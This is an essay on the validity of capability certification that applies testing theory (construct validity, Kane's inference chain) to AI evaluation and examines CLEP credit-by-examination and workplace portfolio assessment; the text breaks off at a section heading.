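# Independent certification of AI capabilities and its validity

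## What a capability certificate claims and what makes it valid

A capability certificate is a formal statement by an examiner that a person or a system meets a stated standard of ability. It is for people who have to rely on that ability but cannot check it themselves, such as a patient choosing a surgeon or a company buying software. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, trace the practice to tariffs on medical practitioners around 2000 BCE. They cite estimates from 2015 that more than 1,100 professions in the United States require a licence, which covers about 30% of workers. More recently, government institutes, non-profit groups and companies have begun to examine AI systems for much the same purpose. A developer trains a model, an outside body tests it, and buyers, regulators and the public act on the result.

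Independent examiners have not watched the ability develop, whether in a classroom, a workplace or a developer's data centre, and must judge it from a few hours of testing or a few hundred tasks. Validity concerns how much anyone can conclude from so small a sample, a question psychologists and testing bodies have worked on for more than seventy years.

### Certifying the training or examining the result

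One way around the handicap is to certify the training process instead of examining a sample of the results. A degree or an apprenticeship shows that the candidate went through training that usually produces the ability. The equivalent for an AI system would be a supervised development record showing what data the developer trained it on, what the training objective was, and which checks it passed.

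A process certificate misleads when the training did not work. It also depends on the word of trainers, who have their own interests. Margolis and colleagues report the common criticism that professional schools keep weak students because they need the tuition. They also describe how governments in the mid-1800s relaxed some licensing requirements, partly because medical and law schools seemed good enough to vouch for their graduates. More schools opened to meet the demand for training, and by the late 1800s few people still believed that all of them produced equally competent practitioners. A process certificate is also not available to someone who learned the same things elsewhere, which is why some colleges grant credit by examination.

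Examinations cannot test every skill. Michael Kane, a measurement theorist who directed research at the US National Conference of Bar Examiners, compared school assessment with licensing tests in *The Role of Licensure Tests*, published in The Bar Examiner. A school judges its students over several years, through many teachers, and can set projects that take months. It cannot standardise those judgements, so they vary between and within institutions. A licensing test gives every candidate the same tasks under the same conditions, but it lasts only hours or days and can test only the skills that fit its format. Kane concluded that the two assess different things and together give stronger assurance than either would alone. An examiner of a self-taught candidate, or of an AI system whose developer keeps the training private, has only the test to rely on.

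Apprenticeship lets a supervisor see many real performances, but Kane found that supervisors keep interns away from high-risk work, which matters most for public safety. He also found that people who work with a candidate every day find it progressively harder to judge that candidate without bias. Critics of independent examinations, by contrast, complain that practitioners use them to keep qualified competitors out, as medieval guilds did with their entry rules.

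### Evaluation, audit and certification

Evaluation, audit and certification are different activities that often go by the same name. An evaluation produces a finding, such as that a model solved 60 of 100 tasks, without anyone having to decide whether 60 is enough. An audit checks an organisation's conduct and records against requirements set in advance, such as running the tests it promised to run or keeping test items out of the training data. Certification requires a standard, evidence that the candidate meets it, and an examiner who makes the decision and publishes it under the examiner's own name.

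Who performs an assessment matters as much as what they do. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for testing and certifying products, systems and persons, classifies assessments by the assessor's interest in the object being assessed. First-party assessment is done by whoever provides the object, or is the object. Second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser. Third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Under these definitions, consultants who work on a developer's behalf and under its control perform first-party assessment, even when reporting under their own name. Regulators who enforce consumer protection law count as second parties because they represent users.

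Under the standard, the name of the resulting statement depends on who issues it. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a documentation page from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the wording, in which a first party issues a declaration, a third party issues a certification, and neither is by itself a legal guarantee. By this usage, a developer's report on its own model is at most a declaration, however careful the testing. A score published by a third-party evaluator, a body that is neither developer nor buyer, is also not a certificate if nobody has set a passing score.

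ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An independent evaluator may still want a result that favours the developer, because the developer decides who tests its next model.

### What a score stands for

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the founding statement on how to justify an interpretation of a test score. Cronbach and Meehl had both served on an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 to decide what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. Their paper distinguishes several things that people had called validity. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a later outcome that matters. For example, scores on a block test may forecast how well applicants will do a job,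 even if the employer doesn't care whether they can manipulate blocks. Testers establish content validity by defining a universe of tasks and drawing the test items from it systematically.

Neither idea is enough to support the claim that someone is prone to anxiety or has legal competence, because no single outcome or list of tasks captures what such a claim means. Cronbach and Meehl called such an attribute a construct, which testers postulate and assume is reflected in test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of that construct.

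Cronbach and Meehl's worked example is an invented test, X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating needs just that correlation and a description of the sample and conditions. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because X might instead measure something else, such as academic ambition. In the example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl called the set of expected relationships a nomological network and insisted that some of them involve things people can observe. Evidence cannot count against a construct that lacks such a network, and therefore cannot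 support it.

They also showed that the answer may be only a wide range. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a publisher offers a test of creativity and defines creativity as independent of knowledge. If the scores correlate 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 0.40², or 16%, of their reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If they correlate 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that takes some invention, then 0.60², or 36%, is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. On these estimates, creativity accounts for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variation. Validity in this sense is a matter of degree, so a reader learns little from being told only that a test is "valid".

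Forty years later, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* grouped the ways a test can go wrong into two. A test may cover too little of the construct, which Messick called construct underrepresentation. A bar examination without negotiation, for example, omits part of what lawyers do. Scores may also reflect something other than the construct, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. This can lower scores, as when long-winded questions in a history paper hurt poor readers who know the history. It can also raise them, as when a musician has already practiced the piece set for a sight-reading exercise and plays it well without showing any skill at sight-reading. Messick called this construct-irrelevant easiness, and it is the closest match in the older literature to a problem that is now constant in AI testing.

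Messick thought both threats were present in every assessment. He also conceded that people will disagree about what is irrelevant. Skill at explaining mathematics might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had adopted in their standards. So a certifier has to name the construct before anyone can say whether the test measures it.

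Messick included the social consequences of testing in validity itself, which remains disputed. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns, whether a score means what its users take it to mean and whether they should use it for a given purpose. The two are worth separating for certificates, because a hospital may be wrong to let an exam score alone decide who operates even if the exam measures surgical knowledge very well.

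### A driving test in four inferences

Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* turned these ideas into a working method. Whoever relies on a score writes out each step of the argument from the candidate's responses to the final decision, then examines the assumption behind each step. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to the method, lists four inferences (scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and the resulting decision) and advises testers to focus on the most doubtful. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies related reasoning to claims about AI.

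In a road test, for example, an examiner might sit beside the candidate for forty minutes on a weekday morning, on one of several routes near the test centre, and record faults.

Scoring turns what happened in the car into a number on the form. It fails if the examiner mistakes caution for hesitation and marks it as a fault, or passes nearly everyone when in a good mood. The number is then wrong even if the route was typical, the candidate drives the same way every day and the pass mark is sensible. *Validation of educational assessments* lists the selection and training of raters among the evidence relevant to this step.

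Generalisation is the inference from this drive to all the drives the test could have contained, with other routes, mornings and examiners. Even if the examiner marked every fault correctly, the candidate may have passed because this route happened to include no difficult junction. This inference depends on reliability, which the National Academies define as the stability or reproducibility of a test's results. Reliability can be surprisingly low when the tasks are realistic. Kane, in The Bar Examiner, recounts that the US National Board of Medical Examiners spent three years trying to build a dependable bedside examination for medical students. When one observer rated a student in one situation and a second observer rated the same student in another, their agreement was no better than chance. Much of the disagreement arose because the students' performance really did change from case to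 case, so better training of the raters could not remove it. The remedy is to include more separate tasks in the test.

Extrapolation applies a test result to conditions outside the test, such as driving at night, in rain, with friends in the back and no examiner. A young man who drives impeccably on every test route may speed as soon as he is alone. Forty more test drives would not reveal this, because an examiner would be present on all of them. Even if his behaviour does not change, his overall record will be worse than his test score if real journeys include more of the roads on which he is weak.

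The last inference leads to the licence. Someone has to choose a cut score, the lowest score that earns the certificate, and decide what the certificate permits. Even if the test predicts real driving perfectly, the authority may set the cut score so low that it licenses people it knows to be dangerous, or it may let the holder of a car licence drive a lorry. Retakes also affect this inference. Margolis and colleagues point out that they inflate the number of candidates who pass without deserving to. If a driver below the standard has a one in five chance of passing on any attempt and never improves, five independent attempts give her a chance of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of getting a licence.

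A conclusion that uses all four steps depends on each of them holding, and more ambitious claims need more evidence. Margolis and colleagues regard scoring and generalisation as well-understood craft and see the difficulty in extrapolation. Ideal evidence would show that people who pass perform competently in practice and people who fail do not. Nobody can collect that evidence for a compulsory licence, because people who fail never practise.

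When certification is voluntary, certified people can be compared with uncertified ones, and this has been done many times in medicine. Margolis and colleagues cite a study in which board-certified internists were five times less likely than uncertified ones to face disciplinary action, and another that associated treatment by a certified doctor with 19% lower mortality after a heart attack. These are correlations, and doctors who seek certification may also be more diligent or work in better hospitals. Rebecca Lipner of the American Board of Internal Medicine, which certifies internists, also co-wrote the first study. A study with a stronger design, closer to an experiment, compared doctors of similar age before and after a change of policy. It found that those who had to maintain their certification cost Medicare $167 less per patient per year with no loss of quality, though this is mainly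 a result about cost. Kane has a more basic reservation about all such studies, which is that the outcome measure needs its own validity argument.

Kane therefore made a more modest claim for bar examinations, that they cover competencies a lawyer cannot safely lack. A lawyer who doesn't know contract law puts clients at risk, even though knowing it does not make anyone a good negotiator. A failing score is then good evidence that the candidate is unready. A pass rules out certain dangers, but the examination was not designed to guarantee that the candidate will be an excellent lawyer.

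### An examinee with an unknown education

AI testers use some other terms, most of which name places where one of Kane's steps can fail. The test distribution is the population of tasks that the items are drawn from, and extrapolation is the step to tasks or settings outside it. A held-out set contains items that the examiner keeps from the developer and the public so that nobody can train on them. The harness is the software around the model during the test, including its prompts, tools, memory and retries. Elicitation is the testers' effort to draw out the system's best performance. Contamination means that test items, their answers or close variants were in the training data or within the system's reach during the test.

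The harness has no close human parallel. A driving test candidate has one body and one set of habits, but the same model may succeed with one harness and fail with another, so a certificate has to state which combination of model and harness was tested. Weak elicitation produces scores that are too low. This does limited harm when a certificate is meant to show what a system can do, but much more when it is meant to show that a system cannot do something dangerous, because a low score supports that claim only to the extent that the testers tried hard to raise it.

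Contamination is the problem in Messick's example of a sight-reading test where the candidate already knows the piece, but on a much larger scale. In describing the scoring step, Margolis and colleagues assume that candidates have no prior knowledge of the test's specific content. Testing agencies try to keep this true for people by enlarging their question pools and limiting how often each question appears, and a person who does see leaked questions can memorise only so many. A large language model has trained on a substantial part of the public internet, along with material that its developer may not disclose and may not have catalogued item by item. When the model answers correctly, the examiner often cannot tell whether it worked out the answer or had seen it before.

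Held-out items protect against verbatim copies of test questions in the training data. They protect less against near variants, or against a developer training the system intensively on that type of question. This was a smaller worry in earlier machine learning. Salaudeen and colleagues recount that researchers typically tested a system on held-out data from the same distribution as its training data, which supported the narrow claim that the system would do about as well on more data of the same kind. An examiner who does not know the training data cannot tell what counts as "the same kind", and so does not know how much the test, or the work the buyer has in mind, differs from that data.

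Examiners of people also rely on a lot of knowledge that never appears in the test. A bar examiner can ask a one-minute question about a trial that would last weeks, partly because candidates have usually been through law school and partly because examiners know from long experience which abilities tend to go together in people. Someone who can apply the rules of evidence to a written scenario can almost certainly also read a calendar and remember what a client said that morning. Examiners have no comparable experience of which abilities go together in a newly trained model, so the same small sample of tasks gives them less information about everything the test leaves out.

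Practice is still legitimate. Students practise for examinations, and developers train systems on the kinds of problems they want solved. Cronbach and Meehl adopted a rule from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen that a test remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the score, but is a poor test if coaching improves only the score. The rule applies to AI systems with little change, but using it requires a measure of performance from outside the test, which is usually the hardest evidence to get.

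## College credit by examination in the CLEP programme

The College-Level Examination Program (CLEP) lets students in the United States earn credit for a college course by passing a test instead of taking the course. The College Board, a non-profit association of schools and colleges that also runs the SAT, publishes the tests. All candidates in a subject take the same exam, whether they learned the material at home, at work or from library books. Many then go on to college, where teachers who had no part in the exam grade their later work, and those grades provide an outside check on the exam.

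Long before CLEP began in the 1960s, universities examined students they had not taught. The University of London, chartered in 1836, did no teaching of its own in its first decades and only held examinations. From 1858 it let candidates sit most of its degree examinations without having attended an affiliated college. Falkenstern's *Credit by Examination* describes CLEP as a programme of 34 exams at $89 each, which 2,900 colleges accept. *CLEP Me Out of Here* reports more than 100,000 candidates a year. Most are older than the usual college student, and nearly a quarter serve in the military.

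### From a raw score to college credit

Each exam's test development committee chooses the content based on a survey of what colleges teach in the matching course. College Board's *Reliability and Validity* explains that candidates get one point for each correct answer and lose nothing for a wrong one. Statisticians then convert this raw score to a scale from 20 to 80. The conversion differs between versions of the exam, so a candidate who gets an easier version needs more correct answers for the same scaled score.

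Most colleges look to the American Council on Education (ACE), which represents more than 1,600 college and university presidents, for guidance on how much credit to give for a scaled score. College Board's *ACE Credit Recommendations* lists a credit-granting score of 50 for every exam, which is meant to be equivalent to a C in the course. Most exams are worth three semester hours of credit, and some, such as Biology, are worth six. The language exams have a second threshold for two years of study, which is 63 for Spanish.

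The committee for each exam decides how many correct answers deserve a C, and the College Board assigns that number a score of 50, so a uniform 50 does not show that all the exams are equally demanding. ACE's endorsement is therefore mainly a judgement on the procedure. Its reviewers read the exams and the technical reports, and sometimes interview the College Board's staff. Slides from the American Council on Education (2016) describe faculty reviewers with five years of teaching experience who teach related courses, a separate psychometric evaluation, and a decision by consensus.

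Neither the College Board nor ACE can require a college to grant credit. The College Board warns candidates that each college sets its own policy and may depart from ACE's recommendations. Berea College's *College Level Examination Program (CLEP)* policy limits credit to introductory courses and normally requires a score equivalent to a B. The Kansas Board of Regents requires every state university in Kansas to award credit for a score of 50. The same score can therefore earn three semester hours in Kansas and none at Berea. The College Board supplies a measurement and ACE a recommendation, but the college certifies the student, because only the college decides that the student has met its standard and puts the credit on a transcript.

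### Setting the cut score with the Angoff method

The College Board asks people who teach the course to judge how much psychology, for example, a person must know to deserve a C, because no statistical procedure can determine this. College Board's *Setting Standards* describes panels of 15 to 20 college teachers who use a modified form of a method that William Angoff introduced in 1971. The panel first defines what A, B, C and D students can do. Each judge then estimates, for every exam question, what percentage of typical C students would answer it correctly, and does the same for B students.

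The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects from a typical C student. If 70% of C students would get a question right, that question adds 0.7 points to their average score. The panel recommends the average of the judges' totals. In the invented example below, three judges estimate the percentage of C students who would answer each of five questions correctly.

| Question (invented) | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
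|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| 2 | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| 4 | 50 | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 35 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| Expected score out of 5 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

The recommended cut score is 2.9 out of 5, or 58 correct answers on a 100-question exam with the same mix of questions. On that longer exam, the three judges would have recommended 62, 56 and 56. These scores have a standard deviation of about 3.5 questions, so the standard error of their mean is 3.5/√3, or about 2 questions. Another panel of three could easily have recommended 56 or 60. A larger panel would be more precise, since sixteen judges who disagreed to the same extent would reduce the standard error to about 0.9 questions.

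A larger panel does not correct a mistake that all the judges share. If they all overestimate their C students, for example, they will set the cut too high. Perhaps for this reason, the test development committee sets the final cut, after looking at the disagreement among judges, the measurement error of the exam and how past candidates performed. The standard also depends on what a C means in the judges' classrooms. If students can get a C in introductory sociology without learning much sociology, a CLEP pass at the same level will not guarantee that a candidate knows much sociology either.

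### Misclassified candidates near the line

Even a perfectly chosen cut score will misclassify some people, because candidates would not get the same score on every version of the exam. The College Board calls a candidate's average score over all possible versions the "true score", and uses "standard error of measurement" for the typical distance between the candidate's actual scores and that average. About 68% of a candidate's scores would fall within one standard error of the true score, and about 95% within two.

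Suppose the standard error near the passing score of 50 is 4 scaled points and errors follow a normal curve. A candidate with a true score of 46 should fail, but she passes about 16% of the time, when measurement error adds at least 4 points (one standard error). A candidate with a true score of 52 should pass but fails about 31% of the time. At a true score of 58 the risk of failing is only about 2%, so nearly all wrong results go to candidates with true scores close to 50.

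A college can keep out more unready students by requiring a higher score, as Berea does, but it then denies credit to more students who are ready. Suppose students are ready if their true score is at least 50, and that 100 candidates have a true score of 46 and another 100 have a true score of 52. With the cut at 50, about 16 of the unready candidates get credit and 31 of the ready ones miss it. Raising the cut to 54 reduces the first number to about 2 but raises the second to 69. The better policy depends on how bad it is to send an unprepared student into the next course, compared with making a prepared one pay for a course she doesn't need.

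The real error is probably somewhat larger than the published figures imply. The College Board estimates reliability from how consistently candidates answer the questions within one sitting. This accounts for chance in which questions came up, but not for a bad night's sleep, which would lower performance across the whole exam.

### Grades in the next course

A college that grants credit for College Algebra assumes that the student can handle the mathematics that comes next. In Kane's terms, this is a claim about extrapolation. Feng and Wyatt (2025) tested this kind of claim in *The Validity of CLEP Scores for Course Placement Decisions* for seventeen exams in five subject areas. Both work in research at the College Board.

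Feng and Wyatt used college records of students who finished high school in 2017, 2018, 2020, 2021 or 2022 and went straight to a four-year college. They used each college's published policy to identify students who had a high enough CLEP score to skip the introductory course and had skipped it. The comparison group had no CLEP score in the subject and had taken the introductory course on campus. Feng and Wyatt compared the two groups' average grades in the next course, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). Some of their results follow.

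| Exam | Average grade of credit holders | Average grade of students who took the course | Difference | Number of credit holders | Number who took the course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of the United States I | 3.73 | 2.91 | 0.82 | 43 | 17,565 |
| Introductory Psychology | 3.82 | 3.22 | 0.60 | 21 | 13,175 |
| Principles of Macroeconomics | 3.57 | 3.03 | 0.54 | 10 | 10,031 |
| College Algebra | 3.16 | 2.68 | 0.48 | 127 | 14,474 |
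| Biology | 3.43 | 2.98 | 0.45 | 52 | 8,284 |
| College Mathematics | 3.09 | 2.69 | 0.40 (not significant) | 16 | 733 |
| Spanish Language | 3.59 | 3.48 | 0.11 | 273 | 3,574 |
| Calculus | 3.00 | 2.91 | 0.09 (not significant) | 55 | 21,237 |

Credit holders had the higher average on all seventeen exams, and the difference was statistically significant on all but Calculus, College Mathematics and French. Feng and Wyatt concluded that students with CLEP credit do at least as well as students who took the introductory course.

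Few students in the sample were credit holders. The College Board (2025), in a one-page summary with the same title, refers to over 183,000 students at 65 institutions, but the groups for the seventeen exams add up to 182,247 students who took the course and only 1,005 credit holders. The two figures together match the summary's total, so anyone who appears under several exams has probably been counted each time. Macroeconomics has only ten credit holders. With groups this small, a non-significant result is weak evidence that two groups are alike. The 0.40 gap in College Mathematics was not significant, but it is as large as gaps that were significant for other exams.

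The study also does not provide new confirmation of earlier work. Feng and Wyatt (2024) published a version covering seven exams. The 2025 version adds the high-school class of 2022, but the counts and grades for those seven exams are the same in both versions.

### Do the grades support the claim?

The comparison may be biased because credit holders chose to sit the exam. A first-year student who looks up the rules, pays a fee and prepares for an optional test is probably more motivated than the average student, and would probably have earned better grades anyway. Feng and Wyatt did not adjust for high-school grades or any other student characteristic. They also averaged across colleges, so part of a gap could reflect easier grading at the colleges with more credit holders.

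Barry (2013), in *A Comparison of CLEP and Non-CLEP Students with Respect to Postsecondary Outcomes*, matched students in one southeastern state on high-school grades, ethnicity, eligibility for subsidised school lunches and several other characteristics. She compared 721 students who had passed the College Algebra exam with 722 who hadn't, and found no difference in their later mathematics grades. In English, with about 1,800 students in each group, those who had passed the composition exam still did better. Her students differ from Feng and Wyatt's, but the lack of an advantage in mathematics suggests that some of the 0.48 gap for College Algebra comes from who takes the exam. The mathematics result still supports the exam, since a college only needs students with credit to do as well as the others.

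Moulder, Abdulla and Morgan (2005), in *Validity and Fairness of CLEP Exams*, compared CLEP candidates with other students in the same classrooms at eleven colleges, which removes most differences in course difficulty and grading. In the next course, candidates who had earned an exemption got higher grades than their classmates, by about 0.4 of a grade point in English and 0.6 in mathematics. Moulder and colleagues acknowledged that motivation very likely influenced these grades, but argued that this did not matter because they only wanted to check that exempted students perform well. That is a reasonable position for a college deciding whether to keep accepting CLEP, but the result does not establish that the exam measures algebra, because a test of pure diligence might produce the same result.

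The 2025 comparison also leaves out people who failed the exam. This matters because the study pools everyone at or above the college's threshold and doesn't report grades by score. The average credit holder may have scored 60, so a good average grade would be weak evidence about how students who scored 50 did. To judge whether the threshold is in the right place, a college would want to see grades from students on both sides of it.

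Moulder and colleagues did include some students who scored below the cutoff. Thirty-two who had missed the mathematics exemption took a later mathematics course anyway and averaged 2.8, 0.2 above their classmates. Thirty who did the same in English also averaged 2.8, 0.1 above their classmates. Both groups did worse than the exempted students, who averaged 3.2 in mathematics and 3.3 in English, so scores do seem to predict grades. But both groups kept up with their classmates, so there is no sign that students become unready just below 50. I would not rely on this result, because it comes from only sixty-two students, some of whom may have had other preparation.

 

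The 35 students who missed the exemption and took the introductory algebra course beat their classmates by half a grade point. They may have remembered some algebra from preparing for the exam, or they may be the sort of people who sign up for optional exams. Either way, comparing candidates with non-candidates favours the candidates, even those who failed.

The 2025 sample also leaves out the people for whom CLEP matters most. Feng and Wyatt studied recent school leavers at four-year colleges, but the typical CLEP candidate is older, and many candidates are soldiers or students at two-year colleges. A nineteen-year-old who skips College Algebra has probably done mathematics within the past two years, while a thirty-five-year-old sergeant may not have, so the nineteen-year-old's good grades are weak evidence about the sergeant.

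Finally, the College Board was studying its own product, which makes this first-party evidence in the ISO/IEC vocabulary. The older studies are no more independent, because Barry worked at the College Board, and Moulder and colleagues worked there and at the Educational Testing Service, another test-making organisation. This does not make the grades wrong, and Moulder and colleagues were frank about the limits of their data. A sceptical college can run its own study through a free College Board service. The College Board advises colleges to use students' grades in the course they are placed into, not the course they skip, which is the right test of readiness.

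### The effect of receiving credit

*The Impact of Prior Learning Assessments on College Completion and Financial Outcomes* (Boatman, Hurwitz and colleagues, 2019) deals with self-selection by comparing candidates only with other candidates. It uses regression discontinuity, which relies on the measurement error near the passing score. A student who scores 50 and a student who scores 49 both chose to sit the exam and know about the same amount, and luck largely decides which of them passes and gets credit. If graduation rates rise smoothly with scores and then jump at the passing score, the jump is the effect of the credit.

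The team matched more than 800,000 exams taken between 2008 and 2015 to national records of enrolment and graduation, and compared students on either side of each college's own threshold. The design works as long as candidates cannot control which side they land on. They can hardly aim for a score of exactly 50, because the number of correct answers required varies between versions of the exam. However, a student who tests before enrolling could pick a college whose threshold she has already met, which would make the two groups less alike.

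College Board's *CLEP and Completion* (2017) gives results from an early version of the study. Among students at two-year colleges, 32.9% of those who missed the threshold by one point completed an associate degree. Earning credit raised the rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of about 17%. For bachelor's degrees at four-year colleges, the gain was 1.2 points, a relative increase of 2.6%, perhaps because one exam covers a smaller share of a longer degree. The published paper reports a 5.5% relative increase in degree completion overall and a 1.6% increase in estimated income, which Falkenstern puts at about $1,200 a year. Smith, Hurwitz and Avery had already used the same design in *Giving College Credit Where it is Due* (2015) to study Advanced Placement exams, which students take in high school. They also found that a higher reported score improved college completion.

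These effects are far smaller than the gaps found in simple comparisons. Falkenstern cites research in which 71% of students with credit by examination at public two-year colleges graduated, against 18% of students with no credit for prior learning. The gap is 53 percentage points, compared with 5.7 at the threshold. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the students in the first earned 16 credits on average and the second measures the effect of passing one exam. Still, the extra credits are unlikely to account for most of the difference between the two figures.

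The regression-discontinuity result is the stronger piece of research, but it does not show that CLEP measures what students know. The study compares students of nearly equal ability, which makes its estimate credible but also means that the estimate provides little evidence about ability. If the College Board ignored the answers and assigned scores at random, students who received a 50 would still have one course fewer to take and pay for than students who received a 49, and more of them would probably finish. A co-author who works with the College Board offered explanations of this kind in The Conversation, writing that credit shortens the path to a degree and lets students avoid introductory courses that might discourage them.

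It does offer some reassurance about students who barely passed, whose results Feng and Wyatt's averages don't show separately. If these students were badly unprepared, skipping a course might have made them struggle in the next one and lowered their chances of graduating. On average, their chances rose. But a student can graduate without taking another course in the subject, so this is only indirect evidence that she was ready for one.

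A more direct test would use the same design to compare grades in the next course between students just above the threshold who skipped the introductory course and students just below it who had to take it. This would require a great many credit holders with scores close to 50. Feng and Wyatt's sample had 1,005 credit holders across all scores and seventeen exams.

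## Portfolio assessment of learning gained at work

Colleges can also grant credit for learning that no standard exam covers. In portfolio assessment, a student describes what she has learned outside college and attaches evidence, and the college's teachers decide whether she already knows what a particular course teaches. *The PLA Boost* (Klein-Collins, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) describes, under the name Sandra, a woman who spent 35 years with one pharmacy chain and rose from cashier to regional office management. After the company closed in 2017, she enrolled at a community college, completed six portfolios in IT and management, and earned an associate degree in less than two years.

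### One candidate's portfolio

Suppose Dana has run the stockroom of a hardware wholesaler for twelve years and wants credit for a three-credit course in inventory management. The first draft of her portfolio says she has ordered stock since she started the job, and her adviser sends it back. The Council for Adult and Experiential Learning (CAEL), a US non-profit that promotes this kind of assessment, publishes standards that many colleges follow. The first of CAEL's *Ten Standards for Assessing Learning* allows credit only for evidence of learning, not for experience or time spent.

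Dana's reorder point illustrates the difference. Her firm sells 40 boxes of screws a day, delivery takes five days, and she keeps 60 spare boxes in case sales run high. She reorders when stock falls to 40 × 5 + 60, or 260 boxes. Dana might understand this calculation, or she might have spent twelve years using a number her predecessor wrote on the wall. If delivery times doubled, someone who understood the calculation would raise the reorder point to at least 460, and might also keep more spare boxes because total sales vary more over ten days than over five. In her second draft, Dana claims that she can set reorder points and adjust them when conditions change, which an assessor can check.

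She then matches her claims to the outcomes listed for the course. Suppose there are five: forecasting demand, setting reorder points, organising stock counts, judging suppliers and valuing stock for the accounts. Dana has done the first four, but head office always did the valuation. The State of Indiana's *Standards for Assessing CPL and Quality Assurance* (2024) treat prior learning as equivalent to a course if about 70% of the outcomes match, so Dana's four out of five would be enough. This rule gives every outcome the same weight, so Dana could get the credit and then struggle in an accounting course that builds on stock valuation.

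For evidence, Dana attaches her reorder spreadsheet, several sales forecasts, the records of two stock counts, a supplier review and a letter from her manager. Assessors usually ask whether such evidence is authentic, relevant, sufficient and current. The spreadsheet is not authentic evidence if a colleague built it. Her forklift licence is genuine but unrelated to any of the five outcomes. One good forecast is insufficient because it may have been luck. Holly Zanville, who assessed prior learning early in her career and wrote the foreword to *The PLA Boost*, recalls that one of her team's main concerns was whether learning was current, because some students presented learning from 30 years before.

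A teacher of the subject then reads the portfolio, because CAEL requires subject experts to make the decision. Klein-Collins and colleagues write that under its standards a student's description of her work is never enough by itself. The teacher might award the three credits, ask Dana for a written exercise on stock valuation, or refuse. If she could not explain where the 260 came from, the teacher should refuse credit for that part of the claim, no matter how long Dana had done the job.

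### CAEL's standards and the European stages

Several of CAEL's other standards require colleges to share their criteria, train their assessors and review their programmes regularly. Colleges must also base fees on the work of assessing and not on the number of credits awarded, since a college that charged per credit would earn more by approving more claims. Colleges still have some financial interest in approving claims. Klein-Collins and colleagues found that adults with credit for prior learning went on to take 17.6 more credits of ordinary courses than other adults, and presented this as a reason for colleges to expand their programmes. None of the ten standards requires a second assessor or a check on whether assessors agree.

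The Council of the European Union's 2012 recommendation on validating learning gained outside formal education divides the process into four stages: identification, documentation, assessment and certification. Dana identified her learning when she rewrote her first draft, and documented it when she gathered the spreadsheet and the letter. The teacher assessed it by reading the portfolio, and the college certified it by putting credits on her transcript.

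The European model has wider uses than a college portfolio. People can use its stages separately, so a worker might stop after documentation and show the record to an employer. Certification can lead to a full qualification as well as to course credit. Different bodies can also run the process for different purposes. In Sweden, according to Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, education providers validate learning for people who want to enter or shorten a course, while test centres and approved vocational assessors validate it for particular industries. Such a test centre has no tuition to gain from a generous decision, although it may have other interests.

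### Evidence chosen by the candidate

A portfolio can cover work that would not fit into an exam. An examiner can ask Dana to calculate a reorder point, but an exam cannot show how she ran a stockroom through a busy season or dealt with a supplier who kept delivering late. In Messick's terms, the portfolio leaves out less of the construct. The evidence also comes from the kind of work the claim is about, so assessors need to extrapolate less from test conditions to real ones.

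The main weakness is that Dana chooses what the assessor sees. Suppose she has made twelve yearly sales forecasts and needs to attach three good ones. If each forecast had a one in four chance of being good, she would have about a 61% chance of having at least three good ones. If the assessor instead picked three of her forecasts at random, the chance that all three were good would be less than 2%. A colleague who had forecast just as badly for twenty-four years would have a 96% chance of having at least three good ones. Letting candidates choose therefore rewards long experience even when they have learned nothing from it, which CAEL's first standard is supposed to prevent.

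This matters a great deal if the credit implies that Dana usually produces good forecasts, and less if the college only wants to know whether she can produce one at all. An assessor could ask for all twelve forecasts, or for those from three years the assessor chooses.

Authorship is also hard to establish. Workplace documents often have several authors, and a manager who likes Dana may write her a generous letter. Someone else could also write or heavily edit her account of what she learned. CAEL tells colleges to guide candidates actively, so some help is expected, but it is hard to say where advice ends and ghostwriting begins. CLEP avoids most of this problem by having candidates answer at a test centre. A short interview would help with a portfolio. The assessor could open Dana's spreadsheet, double the delivery time and ask her what should change, which would test both her understanding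 and her claim to have built it.

Writing ability can also affect the result. *Portfolio-based prior learning assessment* found that faculty evaluating portfolios were most inclined to consider how students presented their knowledge, their analytical and writing skills, and evidence of reading and research. Writing skill is relevant when the credit is for English composition, but it is mostly irrelevant to what is being assessed in inventory management, where a fluent writer could do better than a more capable stockroom manager. Candidates seem to be aware of this, since one college administrator told Klein-Collins and colleagues that most students prefer either writing or testing and choose their assessment method accordingly.

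The same study found that faculty applied an earlier version of CAEL's standards less often than expected, and gave some weight to the length and intensity of a student's experience. CAEL's 2006 handbook, quoted in Empire State University's guidance, calls the rule against credit for experience the "most important and most frequently violated" rule of quality assurance in the field. It is not surprising that assessors break this rule, since twelve years in a job is easy to verify and sounds impressive, while understanding takes more work to check.

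### Agreement between assessors

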